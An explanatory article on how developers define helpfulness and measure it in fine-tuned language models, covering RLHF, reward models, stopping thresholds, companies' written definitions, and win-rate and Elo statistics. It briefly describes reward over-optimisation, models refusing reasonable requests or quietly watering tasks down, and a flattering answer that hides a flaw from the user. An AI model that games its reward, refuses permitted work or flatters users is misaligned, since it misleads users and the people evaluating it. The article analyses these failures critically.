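# Defining and measuring helpfulness as a criterion for fine-tuned language models

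## Fine-tuning toward a helpfulness threshold

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet, which gives it its command of language and its store of facts. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. For everyday assistants, much of this fine-tuning aims at helpfulness. To pursue that aim, a developer needs a helpfulness criterion, which consists of a written definition of helpfulness, a way to score answers against it, and a threshold score at which the developer treats the goal as met.

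Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without fine-tuning, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush, an executive order, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the place of 2009 in the calendar. In *Lecture 1* of the book's companion course, the fine-tuned model Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences that George W. Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

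*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, attributes language models' unhelpful answers to the pretraining objective. It argues that predicting the next token (a word or part of one) on a web page is a different task from following instructions "helpfully and safely", and that making a model larger does not solve the problem. Raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

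### Why nobody can train on "be helpful" directly

Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise or lower a computed number. In pretraining, that number is easy to compute because the model's prediction can be checked against the real next word. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for good results, is also simple when the reward is easy to determine. In noughts and crosses, the rules determine who has won. In Lambert's example of a thermostat that learns to hold a room at 70°F, a thermometer provides all the information needed to compute the reward. But no comparable instrument exists to score an answer to a person who types "my house is too hot".

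One approach is to have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues started with this step, using about 13,000 prompts. Imitation trains the model to answer, but it provides no measure of how good the model's own answers are. Having a person mark every answer during training, 1 for good and 0 for bad, would provide that measure, but it would take more time and money than most developers have. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a compromise. People judge a limited set of answers, and a separate model learns to predict their judgements and then does the marking in their place.

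### From a hot house to a reward

DeepLearning.AI, the education company of machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, launched the course *Generative AI with Large Language Models* with Amazon Web Services in 2023, and 436,084 people have enrolled in it on Coursera. The course uses the hot house as its teaching example, and one student's notes, *Week 3 Part 1*, follow the lecture closely.

The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and has it produce several answers to each of many prompts. A human rater then ranks the answers to each prompt by helpfulness. In an example from the slides of *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 18 Preference Annotation RLHF* (2025), the model gives three answers, A, B and C, to the prompt "my house is too hot". B comes first because it tells the user something that can cool the house. Neither A nor C helps much, and the instructors suppose that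 the rater puts C last because it disagrees with the user. The ranking B, A, C gives three pairs, in which B beats A, B beats C, and A beats C. In each pair, the preferred answer gets a 1 and the other a 0. Ranking N answers gives N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which makes efficient use of a rater's time. According to the same slides, InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

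The ranking already rewards agreement with the user, which is not part of what "helpful" means. A mistaken user may need disagreement, but the pair in which A beats C trains the model to treat disagreement as unhelpful. That pair also counts as much as the one in which B beats C, although B addresses the problem and A does not, because a ranking records only the order of the responses and not how much better one is than another.

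Developers can try to control this through written instructions. Under the course's sample instructions, raters choose answers based on correctness and informativeness, may check facts on the internet, may use ties sparingly, and mark a nonsensical answer F instead of ranking it. Several raters usually rank the same set of answers. On the course's slide, a third rater disagrees with the others, and the instructors suggest that the rater may have misunderstood the instructions. But a rater can also understand the instructions and want something else from an answer.

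The pairs then train the reward model. This is usually a language model too, but it takes in a prompt with an answer and returns a single number, r. Training treats the gap between two such numbers as a prediction of how a rater will choose:

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

Suppose two scores from the course, 0.24 for a better answer and −0.53 for a worse one, belong to the same prompt. The formula turns the gap of 0.77 into a 68% chance that a rater prefers the better answer. Training minimises −ln P over all the pairs, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss for this pair is 0.38 if the rater preferred the better answer and 1.15 if the rater preferred the worse one. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability at 68%. A reward of 0.24 therefore means nothing by itself, which makes it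 hard to set a threshold in units of reward.

The reward model also reproduces the raters' judgments only roughly. NVIDIA's training documentation gives a validation accuracy of 69.57% for its example reward model. This is the share of pairs outside the training data for which the model scored the rater's preferred response higher, compared with 50% for random guessing.

From here the training can run without people. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (in 2022 and 2023 usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the parameters slightly so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts and then ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. They can also collect fresh rankings of the best checkpoint's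 answers, train a new reward model on them, and repeat the process.

A model that chases reward freely can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well, a form of over-optimisation. Huang, in *Generative AI with LLMs Week 3 (1)*, another set of student notes, preserves the course's example from a model in training to be less toxic: "Beautiful love and world peace all around." Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. They measure the straying by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a number for how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the starting model gave each of two words a 50% chance, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence at that point is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With no change it would be 0.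 In words, the objective that Lambert sets out is

average reward − β × KL divergence

and the developer picks β. A large β holds the model close to where it began, while a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

### When to stop

The course's instructors tell developers to continue fine-tuning until the model meets some evaluation criterion, "for example, reaching a threshold value for the helpfulness you defined", or until it reaches a maximum number of steps. They suggest 20,000 steps but give no threshold value for helpfulness. The lack of detail is unsurprising, since the lesson on this stage lasts 214 seconds in the edition on DeepLearning.AI's own site, *Generative AI with Large Language Models* (2025).

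A step limit caps the cost of fine-tuning but does not control quality, and a model at step 20,000 may be excellent or ruined. Helpfulness has no units, so a helpfulness threshold cannot be applied like an engineering tolerance. A developer first has to settle several questions, and the InstructGPT work shows how much each one matters.

The developer must first define helpfulness, as the phrase "you defined" indicates. Ouyang and colleagues took "helpful" from "helpful, honest and harmless" and defined it as helping users solve their task. The criteria in the course's sample instructions are instead correctness and informativeness. A correct, informative paragraph on how attics trap heat would do well under those instructions but do little to help someone whose house is hot.

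The mixture of prompts used in training also matters. In the InstructGPT ranking data, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions, and only 1.9% asked it to extract information from a passage. To test other mixtures, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. They compared each model, on customers' prompts, with one trained only to imitate written answers. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons, the FLAN model 29.8%, and the T0 model 26.8%. Both collections teach a model to carry out instructions, but they contain few of the tasks these customers wanted done.

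OpenAI hired 40 contractors, selected through a screening test, to judge the model's outputs. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" states that the method fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers.

A model's win rate also depends on which model it is compared with. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. A developer with a threshold of 80% would have stopped training after the first comparison but continued after the second.

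### The reward is not the check

The reward model already scores every answer during training, so using its average score to decide when to stop is tempting and takes almost no extra computation. The course comes close to recommending this. Yuval's *Notes from course* summarises the evaluation step as computing the reward over a dataset for both the original and the trained model, then comparing the two. The course works through this comparison for toxicity. Its final lab, as described at launch in AWS's *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, also has students measure harmlessness before and after RLHF. The course includes no worked evaluation of helpfulness, the quality in the stopping rule.

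Training is designed to raise the reward, so reaching a threshold on the average reward mostly shows that the optimiser worked. If a reward model agrees with raters on 70% of pairs, a checkpoint can score higher by improving or by producing more of the answers that the reward model overrates, and the average can't distinguish the two. The evaluation used to decide when to stop training therefore has to be separate from the training reward, even if both are called helpfulness.

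Ouyang and colleagues trained against the reward model and evaluated the results separately, by having people compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. AWS did something similar on a small scale in a tutorial on its machine learning blog. Human annotators chose between answers from before and after RLHF on 100 test prompts, judging by helpfulness and harmlessness. With a sample of 100, the 95% margin of error around an even split is roughly ten percentage points either way.

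Even InstructGPT's evaluation was not fully separate from its training. Most of the people who judged the finished model came from the group whose rankings had trained the reward model, so any preference peculiar to that group would have raised both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the result was probably not due to a quirk of the original group. The researchers called the experiment preliminary and left open how the models would perform with broader groups of users.

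### Training in 2026

The 2022 recipe is now one part of a larger process. Lambert divides current post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, into instruction tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards come from tasks whose results a program can check directly, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass its tests. Developers also use rubrics, which list the requirements for answering a particular prompt. A language model prompted to act as a judge scores each answer against the rubric. If a user asks how to cool a hot house, the rubric might require at least one step the user can take tonight.

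The proportions have changed quickly. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 checkable prompts. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, relied far more on checkable problems and ended with a round that combined checkable rewards with preference reward models. Its developers ran the main reasoning stage "until convergence" on a set of benchmarks. This differs from stopping at a threshold because training ends when the scores stop rising, whatever their level.

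By 2026 several developers were training specialist models separately and then training a single student model to learn from all of them. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and more than ten behind NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This method has no single training run that the course's rule could end. A developer can still set a helpfulness threshold, but has to test the merged student against it after the specialists have finished training.

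## What a developer can mean by helpfulness

The makers of the best-known assistants have told their raters to look for quite different things when judging helpfulness. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, even contains two definitions. The one in the introduction describes behaviour that a rater can observe. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, provided it is harmless, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks follow-up questions when it lacks necessary details. Ideally, it also redirects ill-informed requests. For example, if someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions and poorly suited to websites, the assistant might suggest another approach.

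In an appendix, the same researchers define a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests. A rater can check whether an answer is concise, but would need to know who the user is and what happens to them afterwards to check whether it serves their best interests. Askell and colleagues note that "interests" could mean a person's preferences, the preferences they would have after careful thought, or their wellbeing. They also leave open whose interests count and how to combine them when they differ. The researchers don't expect anyone to answer these questions with certainty, but they warn that training may favour some answers without anyone having chosen them.

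The best-interests definition is also hard to separate from other criteria. If harm is never in a person's interest, and failing to do something in a person's interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same criterion. Askell and colleagues kept both because they found it easier in practice to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit. They also considered adding "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them. This would have made following instructions a separate criterion from helpfulness.

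The behavioural definition is probably quicker to apply and easier for raters to agree on, but it could lead them to reward a quick attempt at the wrong task. The interface that collected people's choices used neither definition. Its usual instruction was to pick the most helpful and honest response.

### Leaving the word to the raters

A year later, many of the same researchers deliberately stopped defining the word. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a training method and mostly let crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) interpret "helpful" as they saw fit. Each worker opened a chat, asked for help with any text-based task, and at every turn chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. The researchers thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that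 are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They hoped that the variety of the data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of close checking.

When the researchers reviewed their first workers, all based in the United States, they found that about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. They chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied each worker's conversations were, because they guessed that people who write well also judge well. At that stage, "helpful" meant roughly what a small group of fluent writers in the United States preferred.

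Bai and colleagues gave the workers one piece of guidance, that "lying isn't helpful". As the researchers expected, the workers did little fact-checking. They often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have discovered with one click. Raters who go by impression can reward an answer for looking well sourced.

One advantage of the method was that the person judging the answer had also written the request and knew what it meant. But workers wrote most of these requests because the job required it. A worker who asked for help with a business plan may have had no business, and so would never find out if the plan was bad.

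### What OpenAI told its raters

For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that a helpful output should follow the user's intention as well as help them solve their task. According to their examples, the model should write clearly, avoid rambling, and answer the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It should not assume that "football" means the American game. If an instruction is too confusing, it should ask for clarification and explain what is confusing. It should also not invent context. For example, if asked to reply politely to an email, it should not say that the user is busy this week but free next weekend, though it may make up such details in a letter to Socrates.

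Raters also had to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. They were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, which the researchers said they really cared about. Even then, a rater could favour an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, raters asked themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

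So the reward model learned one ordering of the three qualities, and the people who judged the finished model applied another. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 measures overall preference under the second ordering and is not a helpfulness score. Ouyang and colleagues used different orderings because training a model to put truth or safety first sometimes means training it to refuse, and they worried that it would then refuse innocent requests as well. They left that design problem to later work.

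Small wording choices in such instructions may also affect how the trained model answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately, listed the factors involved, and said only at the end that the pumpkin would be destroyed. The researchers suspect that this habit came partly from telling raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. They did not test this by changing the instruction. If they are right, the guidance on humility worked against the guidance on rambling.

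### The definitions of 2026

Both companies now publish long accounts of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), dated 21 January, covers the company's general-access models and plays a part in training them. Askell and Carlsmith, its lead authors, write that by helpfulness they do not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They want the model to attend to five things:

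- **Immediate desires**, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. Someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.
- **Final goals.** A user who asks for one bug to be fixed wants a working program, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them.
- **Background desiderata**, the standards a user would not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.
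- **Autonomy.** If the user wants the bug fixed in a way the model thinks is wrong, the model can object, and should then do it the user's way.
- **Wellbeing**, which means the user's long-term flourishing, pursued without paternalism.

This list is much more specific than "best interests", but it doesn't include a way to weigh its items against each other. A rater using it would still have to decide whether a remark about long-term drawbacks justifies doubling the length of the answer. Askell and Carlsmith do give a test for reliance on the model, which is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve might not endorse having the model write it for them.

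The list of failures may be more useful to raters. It includes refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms, adding too many warnings, lecturing, and doing a watered-down version of the task without telling the user. Each of these could be a rubric item. The list also includes asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. The 2021 definition encouraged such questions without setting a limit, so a model that asked one before every task might have scored well under that definition but would lose marks under this list.

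OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is called helpfulness, but the first comes closest. In remarks quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls it "the foundation of this approach" and explains it as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them.

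That phrase leaves the choice of goals with the user, a point developed in passages of the Spec that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI holds that a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, will fail in cases that users did not anticipate. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants makes a different mistake by substituting its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's later opinion as a decision the user has already made.

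Anthropic and OpenAI both reject defining helpfulness as literal obedience or immediate approval. Anthropic includes the user's long-term wellbeing in helpfulness, whereas OpenAI lists agency and care separately from faithfulness. The assistants may well behave alike, since both companies want the model to voice a concern and then respect the user's choice. But a scoring scheme based on Anthropic's text would count voicing the concern as helpfulness, while one based on OpenAI's might score it separately.

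A long definition can still leave hard cases unresolved. Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI developments closely, complains that in many of the Spec's new examples several reasons already point to the same answer, so the examples give little guidance in difficult cases. Easy examples also give raters little help, because they settle only cases the raters would have agreed on anyway.

An experiment on an earlier version of OpenAI's Spec suggests how much room for interpretation remains. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models from several companies on 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another. In over 220,000 of them, at least two models differed significantly in the values their answers favoured, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged. Some of this disagreement only reflects companies wanting different things.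 But strong disagreement also predicted answers that violated the Spec, and the paper traced part of the problem to the Spec itself. Because the scenarios are deliberately hard, these proportions do not carry over to everyday requests.

### One request under four definitions

Suppose a user pastes in a 340-word cover letter for a bookkeeping job, along with the advertisement, and types "Cut this to 200 words." The advertisement asks applicants to name their payroll certificate, but the letter doesn't mention one. Earlier in the chat, the user said this was their fifteenth application and they were tired of needing help with every letter.

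Four answers each contain a competent 200-word letter. Answer A contains only the letter. Answer B adds one sentence pointing out the missing certificate. Answer C doesn't mention the missing certificate, keeps the user's favourite opening line and tells them the letter is strong. Answer D mentions the missing certificate, marks every cut and briefly explains each one, so that the user can shorten the sixteenth letter without help.

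| What the rater takes "helpful" to mean | Best answer | Why it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the literal instruction | A | The user asked for a shorter letter and got one, with nothing extra to read |
| Serves the underlying goal | B | An employer may reject the application over the certificate, whatever its length |
| Leaves the user satisfied | C | The user sees a polished letter and some praise, and doesn't know anything is missing |
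| Serves the user's long-term interest | D | The user has said they want to stop depending on help |

Word count, grammar and accuracy don't distinguish these answers. If one model always answered in the style of A and another in the style of B, the B model's win rate would be 100% if a sentence in the raters' instructions defined helpfulness by the user's underlying goal, and 0% if it defined helpfulness by the literal request.

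The result for D also depends on the user's earlier remark. Without it, a rater would have no reason to think the user wanted a writing lesson, and D would look like padding. A test that shows raters only the final message therefore excludes most of what the long-term definition covers. Under the satisfaction definition, the result depends on when the user is asked, since they might prefer C on the day and B after the rejection arrives. A later section takes up the empirical question of how often approval and benefit differ in this way.

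### Whose help counts

The discussion so far has considered only the user, but other people can also have a stake in what the assistant writes. For example, the owner of a job-search website may tell its assistant to mention a paid letter-checking service. When a user asks for an application letter, the owner wants the assistant to mention the service, the user wants the letter, and the employer who will read it wants a true account of the applicant.

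Ouyang and colleagues noted this difficulty in 2022, writing that a business that builds on a model might want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want. Their raters could not see the setting in which a request arose. The raters, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers who sent in the prompts all shaped InstructGPT's training. Many of those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these people were the right ones to ask.

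Askell and colleagues thought it very unlikely that one assistant could be fully aligned with any two people, since some of their desires will conflict. Both companies now handle such conflicts by ranking the parties. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. In an explanation that predates the October revision, OpenAI described benefiting humanity as its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

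Anthropic's constitution calls those on whose behalf the model acts "principals." They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Helpfulness usually means helping principals. Other people's interests still matter, but the model does not act on their behalf. Operators can make reasonable product decisions without explaining them.

Under either scheme, the job site's assistant could probably mention the paid service. The employer's interest would limit what the letter may claim, for reasons of honesty and harmlessness, but would not count toward the answer's helpfulness. Raters need to know these rules, and a developer who sells to businesses also needs to show them the business's instructions. A rater who sees only the user's message will mark the advertisement down as clutter, while one who also sees the owner's instruction may mark down an answer that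 omits it. The developer should also score help to the business separately from help to the user, because a single win rate could rise as users do worse.

### From the word to the number

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to find where a measurement like this goes wrong. It adapts a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy, and separates four levels. The broadest is the background concept, which is everything people have in mind when they use the word. From it a developer picks out a precise definition, called the systematised concept. The measurement instrument turns that definition into a procedure, and applying the procedure to particular answers produces the individual scores.

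In the InstructGPT evaluation, the background concept was helpfulness in the ordinary sense, and the definition was following the user's intention and helping with the task. The instrument included the test prompts, the written instructions, the raters and the screen they used. A score was one rater's mark for one output, such as 5 out of 7. Bai and colleagues went almost directly from the concept to the instrument. They avoided an argument about definitions, but without a written definition nobody can check whether the crowdworkers' choices measured what they were meant to measure.

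A helpfulness score is valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable to the extent that repeated measurements agree. Raters who always choose the longer answer will agree with each other perfectly, but their scores will measure length rather than helpfulness. Validity can fail at any step from concept to score. The definition may leave out part of the concept, as "carries out the instruction" does. The instrument may leave out part of the definition, for example when the definition mentions long-term interest but raters see only one message. Raters may also misapply a sound instrument.

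OpenAI's alignment blog describes a check of this kind for the rubrics the company uses to test whether models follow the Model Spec. Staff write hypothetical answers to each prompt, and people label each one as complying with the Spec or not. The team then marks the same answers with the rubric and compares the results with the human labels. Where they differ, a reviewer works out whether the rubric was wrong, the AI judge misread the rubric, or the person mislabelled the answer. A final score alone wouldn't distinguish these three faults. The method can't detect a fault in the Spec itself, because the Spec is the standard for both the human labels and the rubric.

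Published tests often lack a clear definition of what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About half the benchmarks set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, with a definition that was unclear or contested. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell a real difference from chance. Convenience sampling, or using whatever test questions were easy to obtain, was a feature of 27%. The review covers many kinds of published benchmarks but not the private tests that companies run on their assistants. Still, helpfulness is at least as contested as reasoning, and there is no obvious reason private tests of it would be better defined.

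Bean and colleagues illustrate a risk of convenience sampling with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model can do well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers. The score is valid for that exam but is weak evidence of arithmetic ability in general.

### The test prompts are part of the definition

The same thing happens with helpfulness, and it can decide whether a model passes. A model's overall win rate is an average over the kinds of request in the test, weighted by how common each kind is:

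overall win rate = sum over kinds of (share of test prompts × win rate on that kind)

The same model, judged by the same raters under the same written definition, can pass or fail depending on how many test prompts contain a problem the user hasn't noticed. Suppose a new model looks for such problems, while a baseline model only does what it is told, and all the raters use the underlying-goal definition. When there is a hidden problem, they prefer the new model 90% of the time. When there is none, they prefer it only 40% of the time, because its extra remarks get in the way. If a fifth of the test prompts contain a hidden problem, the new model's win rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. If half of them do, it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%. With a threshold of 60%, the model fails the first test and passes the second.

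Real prompt collections differ widely in the tasks they contain. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the public collections behind the FLAN and T0 models favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The researchers also chose which prompts to include. They took prompts from a web page where customers tried out the models, and left out the requests that customers' finished products were sending. They capped each user at 200 prompts so that a few heavy users could not dominate, which gives occasional users more influence than they would have if every request counted. The data was over 96% English. The researchers also told raters to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. That is sensible when a rater can't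 tell what the user wanted, but it removes many of the cases in which a model would help most by asking for clarification. Raters therefore had few chances to reward asking, even though it was part of their written definition of helpfulness.

The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, to check whether the first set of prompts favoured their own model. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that it didn't. Both sets came from OpenAI's early customers, so the check doesn't rule out other biases in the prompts.

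Crowdworkers who write their own requests introduce a different bias. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and they suspected that experienced workers drifted toward more esoteric conversations. High ratings from these workers would have shown that a model could keep an experienced and perhaps slightly bored chat partner interested, which is quite different from helping a member of the public with a tax form.

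For a model already in wide use, a random sample of real users' requests is probably the best starting point for a test. But what people ask depends on what they think the model can do. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it was bad at following them, so the researchers had to have raters write the first ones by hand. A test drawn only from requests sent to GPT-3 would have contained few of the kinds that InstructGPT turned out to handle well.

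## Turning judgements of answers into a score

Raters or AI judges apply a definition of helpfulness to answers to a set of test prompts. Developers can turn the resulting judgements into a score in three ways. In comparisons, the judges choose the more helpful of two answers. With rating scales, they rate how helpful a single answer is. With rubrics, they check whether an answer meets each requirement on a list. All three methods can produce a score of 60%, but its meaning depends on the method.

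### From choices to points

A rater who compares two answers doesn't need a fixed idea of what a good answer is worth, so comparisons are quick to collect. They are harder to add up, especially when some models have met each other more often than others. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a positive strength, w, and assumes that

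P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three comparisons in four. Now write each strength as w = exp(s), where s is the model's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A reward model predicts raters' choices with the same formula, but it scores each answer separately, whereas here each model gets one score for all its answers in the test. A program adjusts the scores until the raters' choices are as probable as possible. With only two models, the difference in scores can be calculated directly as ln(wins / losses).

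Leaderboards usually report the result in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The Elo formula has the same shape, but a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

The two formulas agree if one unit of s equals 400 / ln 10 (about 174) Elo points. Bai and colleagues use this figure to convert their reward model's scores to Elo scores. They print the Elo formula without the minus sign, which is correct only if the difference is the opponent's score minus the model's own. A lead of one unit of s gives a win rate of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Two units give 88% and three give 95%, so equal steps in score add less and less to the win rate.

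Converting rewards into win rates works only if the reward model predicts raters' choices well. Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward model agreed with the raters at each size of score gap. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula very closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The check covers the range of scores in the collected data, and the researchers found that the link between rewards and win rates no longer held when training pushed rewards much higher.

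### The baseline behind a win rate

The same team also hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives high-quality, helpful and honest answers, and asked crowdworkers to choose between the writers' answers and their model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's answers about 57% of the time. The gap is ln(0.57 / 0.43), or 0.28 units, which is about 49 Elo points.

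That is a small lead, and the writers still won 43 of every 100 comparisons. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the result may not represent real tasks and that nobody had deliberately looked for requests the model handled badly. The result also doesn't measure how good either set of answers was. If the writers had misunderstood what an assistant was for, a model could have beaten them and still given poor answers.

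A win rate is meaningful only relative to its baseline. When GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT's win rate over it fell from 85% to 71%, which reduced its Elo advantage from about 301 points to about 156. A model compared with itself must score 50%, however good it is. For this reason, *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a helpfulness win rate of exactly 50.00% for its starting model.

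The scale can change even when the baseline model stays the same. Bai and colleagues found that their early models' Elo scores were closer together than those of similar models in the group's previous paper. They thought the main cause was switching off top-p sampling, which limits a model to its more probable next words. Their newer models gave better answers without it. The pool of workers might also have changed, or the workers might have come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models. To compare win rates from different months, a developer has to keep the prompts, raters and sampling settings the same as well as the baseline, and can't do much about rising expectations.

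### Ties and circles

Raters often see no difference between two answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a tie. Suppose a new model wins 30 comparisons against its baseline, loses 20 and ties 50. The developer can report any of these:

- 60%, by dropping the ties
- 55%, by counting each tie as half a win
- 30%, by counting only outright wins
- 80%, by counting every comparison the model did not lose

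All four are honest if the developer says which one was used. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) drop ties and report wins divided by wins plus losses. Bai and colleagues did something similar at an earlier stage. Their interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred an answer, and they discarded every comparison with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Both methods keep only the cases where raters saw a difference, so a win rate of 60% could be based on half the prompts or on a twentieth of them. Publishing the number of ties would show readers how many prompts were left out.

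The formula also assumes that preferences fall into a single order. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at nine to one, or 90% of the time. Real preferences can instead form a cycle. Raters may prefer A to B because it is more thorough, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter. If each of these preferences holds 60% of the time and every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are identical, and the formula predicts 50% for every pair even though raters had a clear preference in each. A developer whose threshold is a win rate over a particular baseline should therefore compare the two models directly rather than infer the result from how each did against others.

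### The public arena

The largest public collection of such comparisons comes from Arena, a website that was called Chatbot Arena, and then LMArena, until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and excludes any votes cast later, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Arena has released its ranking code as an open-source package.

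Visitors see only the answers, so a long, well-formatted answer can win on looks. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment for this. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, it adds a term for style to the usual formula:

P(left answer wins) = logistic(s_left − s_right + γ × style difference)

The program fits γ, the effect of style, at the same time as the models' scores. The style difference for length is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The adjustment also covers the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

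Suppose, hypothetically, that γ is 0.6 and two models have the same score. If one writes 600 tokens and the other 200, the style difference is 400 / 800, or 0.5, which adds 0.3 to the gap. The longer answer then wins 57% of the time with no advantage in substance, which is as big a lead as the 2022 model had over the professional writers.

On the 2024 leaderboard, the adjustment moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the day and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B substantially. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and formatting had a smaller effect. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

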